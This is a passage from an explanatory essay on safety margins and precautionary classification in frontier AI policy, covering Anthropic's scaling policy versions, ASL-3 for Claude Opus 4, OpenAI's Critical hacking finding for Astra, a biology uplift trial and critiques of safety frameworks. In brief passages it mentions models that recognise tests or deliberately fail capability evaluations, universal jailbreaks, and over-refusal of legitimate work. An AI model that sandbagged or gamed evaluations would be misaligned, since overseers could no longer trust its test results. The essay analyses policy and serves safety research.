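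If one of those nine questions could lead to an epidemic, the margin may be justified despite the burden on legitimate users. The developer can also reduce that burden by giving vetted biologists access to a less restricted version, a kind of staged access that the Code lists among its examples of safeguards. The burden is a stronger objection to a uniform margin than to one that varies with the severity of the harm, and the Code allows for variation by requiring that margins be "appropriate". Where the harm is mild and easy to reverse, such as a chatbot's excessive praise for a poem, even a small margin may do more harm than good.

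Stacking is a subtler problem. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of an attack by multiplying five uncertain quantities, such as the number of people who might try and the chance that the model's safeguards fail. For each, the analyst uses a cautious value that is twice the best estimate and has only a 10% chance of being too low. The final figure is

$$2^5 = 32$$

times the best estimate. If the five errors are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, a result with the same 10% chance of being too low would be only

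$$2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$$

times the best estimate. The stacked figure has about one chance in 480 of being too low, so it is far more cautious than any of the five choices that went into it. A manager who sees only this figure can't tell whether the danger is large or the analyst has added caution at every step, and may start to ignore such warnings.

The obvious remedy is to keep the best estimates, combine the uncertainties once, and report the margin separately, which is roughly what nuclear regulators began to allow in 1988. But the result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all five have one cause, they rise together, and the figure that has a 10% chance of being too low really is 32 times the best estimate. This is quite possible with AI, because a model that recognises tests could make the estimates of its propensities, its capabilities and how well its safeguards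 work all look too good. An analyst who assumed independence would then understate the risk, even though the method would look more scientific.

Chan's concern that harsher penalties for underestimates encourage developers to overestimate is easy to quantify for a simple penalty. If each unit of underestimation costs k times as much as a unit of overestimation, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by naming the value that has a chance of

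$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of being high enough. With k = 9, that is a value with a 90% chance. Given errors like OpenAI's typical ones, the forecaster would report about 2.2 times the best estimate. If the regulator, unaware of this, then doubled the figure as a precaution, the total margin would be over 4, and neither of them would have chosen it.

The regulator can avoid this by asking for two numbers, a best estimate and a cautious upper limit, and scoring each with its own rule. A developer who padded the best estimate would lose points on it. Over many forecasts, the regulator could also check whether about 10% of the observed rates exceeded the upper limits. If none did, the limits were probably too high, and if a third did, they were too low.

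The opposite incentive, to underestimate the risk, may be stronger under the Code. Signatories choose their own margins and want to sell their models, so a company could meet a demand for a large margin by starting from an optimistic estimate. A factor of 3 on an estimate that is three times too low leaves no margin. Scoring the best estimates would also expose this, at least for faults that happen often enough to be counted.

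## Treating a model as dangerous when the danger cannot be ruled out

Developers often can't tell whether a new model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Several times since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with precautionary classification, applying the safeguards they had planned for dangerous models without having shown that the new model was dangerous. Anthropic had first used a fixed factor of computing power, which was more like an engineer's safety margin, but dropped it after a year.

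### A buffer of six times the computing power

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the safeguards the company had ready.

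A model's abilities grow during training, so it could become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. To leave a buffer, it also aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

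The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose the tests trigger at a level T, so that the danger begins at 6T. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below T, finds nothing, and tests again just below 4T. The remaining allowance is then

$$\frac{6T}{4T} = 1.5$$

so training could use half as much compute again before the model became dangerous. If the run had taken 60 days to get that far at a constant speed, staff would have about 30 days to finish the tests while training continued. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without a new training run.

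The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how much compute would make a model dangerous, which nobody knew. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

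Anthropic dropped the factor of six from the second version of the policy that same month. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval and extended the three-month interval to six months.

The second version instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous capability. Anthropic could now need the stricter safeguards because it was unable to show that a model was safe without them, whereas under the original policy a positive test result triggered them.

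### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

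Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some test tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and didn't approach the thresholds. Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model before it had these results, because it wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use.

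Because of this decision, Anthropic used additional language models as classifiers to check users' messages and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report such methods, and tightened security around the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It reserved the right to return to the weaker safeguards if further tests showed that they were enough.

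### What Anthropic kept and dropped in 2026

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when Anthropic launched Opus 4 described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, describes the change as dropping the commitment to pause. It adds that an escape clause had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones.

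Anthropic argues that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. In its current policy, it promises to delay development only in narrow circumstances, all of which involve models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In another, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

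Anthropic kept its existing precautions and still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must discuss the risk that remains after safeguards.

Anthropic handled its threshold for automating AI research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher, differently. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also stopped promising the detailed safety argument that reaching the old threshold would have required.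 A company that can no longer rule out a danger may therefore add safeguards, as with Opus 4, or revise the definition of the danger. The old threshold may well have been too low, but the timing of the change makes it harder for outsiders to trust the next one.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the definitions of the two main danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

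| Date | Model | OpenAI's decision | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Safeguards against biological misuse became a condition of release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in hacking | Safeguards against hacking became a condition of release |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical level in hacking not ruled out | Safeguards had to cover development too |
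| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical level in hacking declared | Only selected testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first |

ChatGPT agent carries out tasks for users with a browser and other tools, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model. For both, "treated as" means that OpenAI applied the rules for High models without claiming to have proved that the model had the capability.

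The August decision on Astra was also precautionary, but in September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Accounts it considers higher risk get a version of Astra that refuses a broader range of requests.

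### What a laboratory trial could settle about biology

The biology decisions were based on a fear that AI would help novices do dangerous laboratory work. A randomised trial that Anthropic supported tested this with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical individual task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

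The trial was too small for its completion rates to show that the companies' concern was unfounded. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and only four people with AI and five without it finished. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

The estimate for individual tasks uses more of the data but is also inconclusive. Take someone who had believed that there was a 30% chance that AI doubles success on a typical task, and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. If 0.74 to 2.62 is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is about 0.9 times as likely under doubling as under no effect. The odds of doubling become

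$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 0.9 \approx 0.39$$

which is a probability of about 28%. The trial should hardly have changed this person's mind.

Small effects on single tasks can also compound. If making a weapon required three successive steps, and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by the same factor, the estimate of 1.4 would imply an overall factor of 2.7, and the ends of the interval would imply 0.4 and 18. Real weapons work also involves obtaining materials and recovering from failures over a long period, and AI might help more or less with those than with the tasks in the trial.

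Even a precise result wouldn't show on its own whether the precaution was right. The earlier comparison between the cost of a delay and the expected harm, pH, also applies to safeguards, except that they prevent only a share e of the harm. If C is their cost, they are worth having if

$$p\,e\,H > C$$

Safeguards are worthwhile when the harm they are expected to prevent exceeds their cost. If they would prevent half the harm a dangerous model would cause, and cost a thousandth of that harm, they are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. A developer using this rule would apply safeguards to many models that later turned out to be harmless, so a false alarm isn't evidence of a mistake. But the rule doesn't justify every precaution, because it depends on estimates of the harm and the cost, and an analyst can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile by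 imagining a large enough disaster.

The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent therefore look reasonable if the safeguards imposed little burden and were at least moderately effective. The trial does not show whether the decisions were right. It used models of about the same generation, so it is relevant to both decisions, but it provides little evidence about the more capable models that followed. Anthropic (2026) complains that developers have released stronger models by the time such studies finish.

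### Why hacking was easier to settle

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, while Anthropic still called the evidence on biology ambiguous nine months after launching Opus 4. Hacking is much easier to test because testers can safely run an attack program on their own computers and see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly make a biological weapon to test a model's help, so developers have to use quizzes, expert judgement and harmless laboratory tasks.

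Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

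Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results are much closer to the feared harm than a high score on a biology quiz is.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't fully match the wording of the threshold. One of the threshold's two alternative conditions requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI describes expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. The other requires a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI weighed all the evidence to reach its conclusion, so the finding still involves judgement. AISI's later results support the finding, since Astra took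 control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run.

The August precaution was therefore well founded as far as Astra's capabilities were concerned. But this is one case, and OpenAI didn't say how likely it thought a Critical finding was. Its phrase "cannot rule out" would have been true whether the chance was 2% or 90%. If it had said 60%, anyone could have scored the forecast on 1 September.

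### What the caution costs

Wrongly blocked requests are the most visible drawback. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it considered some inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of uses. It also expected the classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computation. It gave no figure for either. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, which reduces the burden on researchers Anthropic already knows.

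OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They can stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI didn't say how often these interruptions would happen, so a business couldn't estimate from the announcement how many of its tasks would fail.

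OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures don't count requests blocked by separate filters. Without a matching figure for legitimate requests, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from refusing more requests of every kind.

It is hard to tell how much of Astra's delay was due to its Critical classification. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI doesn't separate the two delays or estimate what either cost.

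Restricting access also hinders defensive security work, because people who defend computers need the same skills as attackers. A model that can find unknown flaws in a browser can help the browser's developers fix them. If OpenAI keeps that ability from most defenders, some flaws will stay open for longer, and attackers with other tools may find them first. OpenAI's plan to start with a small group of testers and then expand access for defensive work is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't estimate how many defenders must wait or for how long.

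In its 2026 review, Anthropic says that it implemented ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is useful evidence that the safeguards are practical for a large developer. But it doesn't cover the burden on users, and Anthropic doubts that the stronger safeguards that more capable models might need will be as practical.

### Whether the policies claim too much confidence

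Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies' safety policies confuse what a test measures with what a model can do. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI. They examined five policies, including Anthropic's from March 2025 and OpenAI's from December 2023, and inserted the words they thought were missing. For example, where Anthropic had written that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for its current models, they added "we believe".

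Capability tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do, so they can miss dangerous capabilities. If a developer applies safeguards only after a positive test, any dangerous model that the test misses will not have them.

The size of that risk can be worked out if one is willing to guess the inputs. Let π be the chance that a model is dangerous, m the chance that the tests miss it, and $f_s$ and $f_b$ the chances that a dangerous model leads to serious harm under strict and basic safeguards. The remaining risk is

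$$R = \pi\big[(1-m)f_s + m f_b\big]$$

With invented values of π = 20%, m = 30%, $f_s$ = 5% and $f_b$ = 50%, R is 3.7%, and missed cases account for about four fifths of it. If the developer applied strict safeguards regardless of the test result, the risk would fall to 1%.

Precautionary classification therefore partly answers the criticism. Anthropic didn't treat the Opus 4 test results as the whole truth about the model. But precaution works less well when results are falsely reassuring than when they are ambiguous. Anthropic became concerned about its models because they did better on weapons-related tasks. If a model deliberately fails such tasks, staff may see no reason for caution.

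It also does nothing about dangers the policy leaves out. If an unlisted danger added another 3% in the example, strict safeguards against the listed one would reduce the total only from 6.7% to 4%. Collman and colleagues give the real case of persuasion, which Anthropic had left out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. They reply that poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate, not to omit the risk.

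Their other main complaint is that none of the five policies provides for estimating the probability of the remaining risks. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They expect an honest calculation to show that AI companies should stop too, but someone who disagrees with that prediction could still want to see the calculation.

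The companies' best reply is that nobody can yet calculate such a number reliably. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't show the risk is high. In this "zone of ambiguity" it applies the safeguards and keeps looking for evidence. A probability based on so little data could make a guess look more reliable than it is, and the abandoned sixfold buffer shows that a figure can be more precise than the science behind it justifies.

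That is a good reason to give a wide range instead of a falsely precise number, but a weak reason to give no estimate. A company that applies costly safeguards must think the danger is likely enough to justify them. If it published even a range such as 5% to 40%, outsiders would know roughly how likely a danger has to be before the company takes precautions. For hacking, later tests could also show whether the company's estimates were accurate. Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty has made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

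Anthropic has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Its current policy requires each Risk Report to analyse the remaining risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk, although the policy calls for reasoning and conclusions without requiring a probability.

Independent assessments support much of the criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%,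 so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The scores cover what companies had promised in writing by 2025, not how well they kept those promises. A company could score badly and still be careful in practice, as Anthropic arguably was in its decision on Opus 4. Checking a company's conduct requires outsiders with access to the evidence. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" in other cases.
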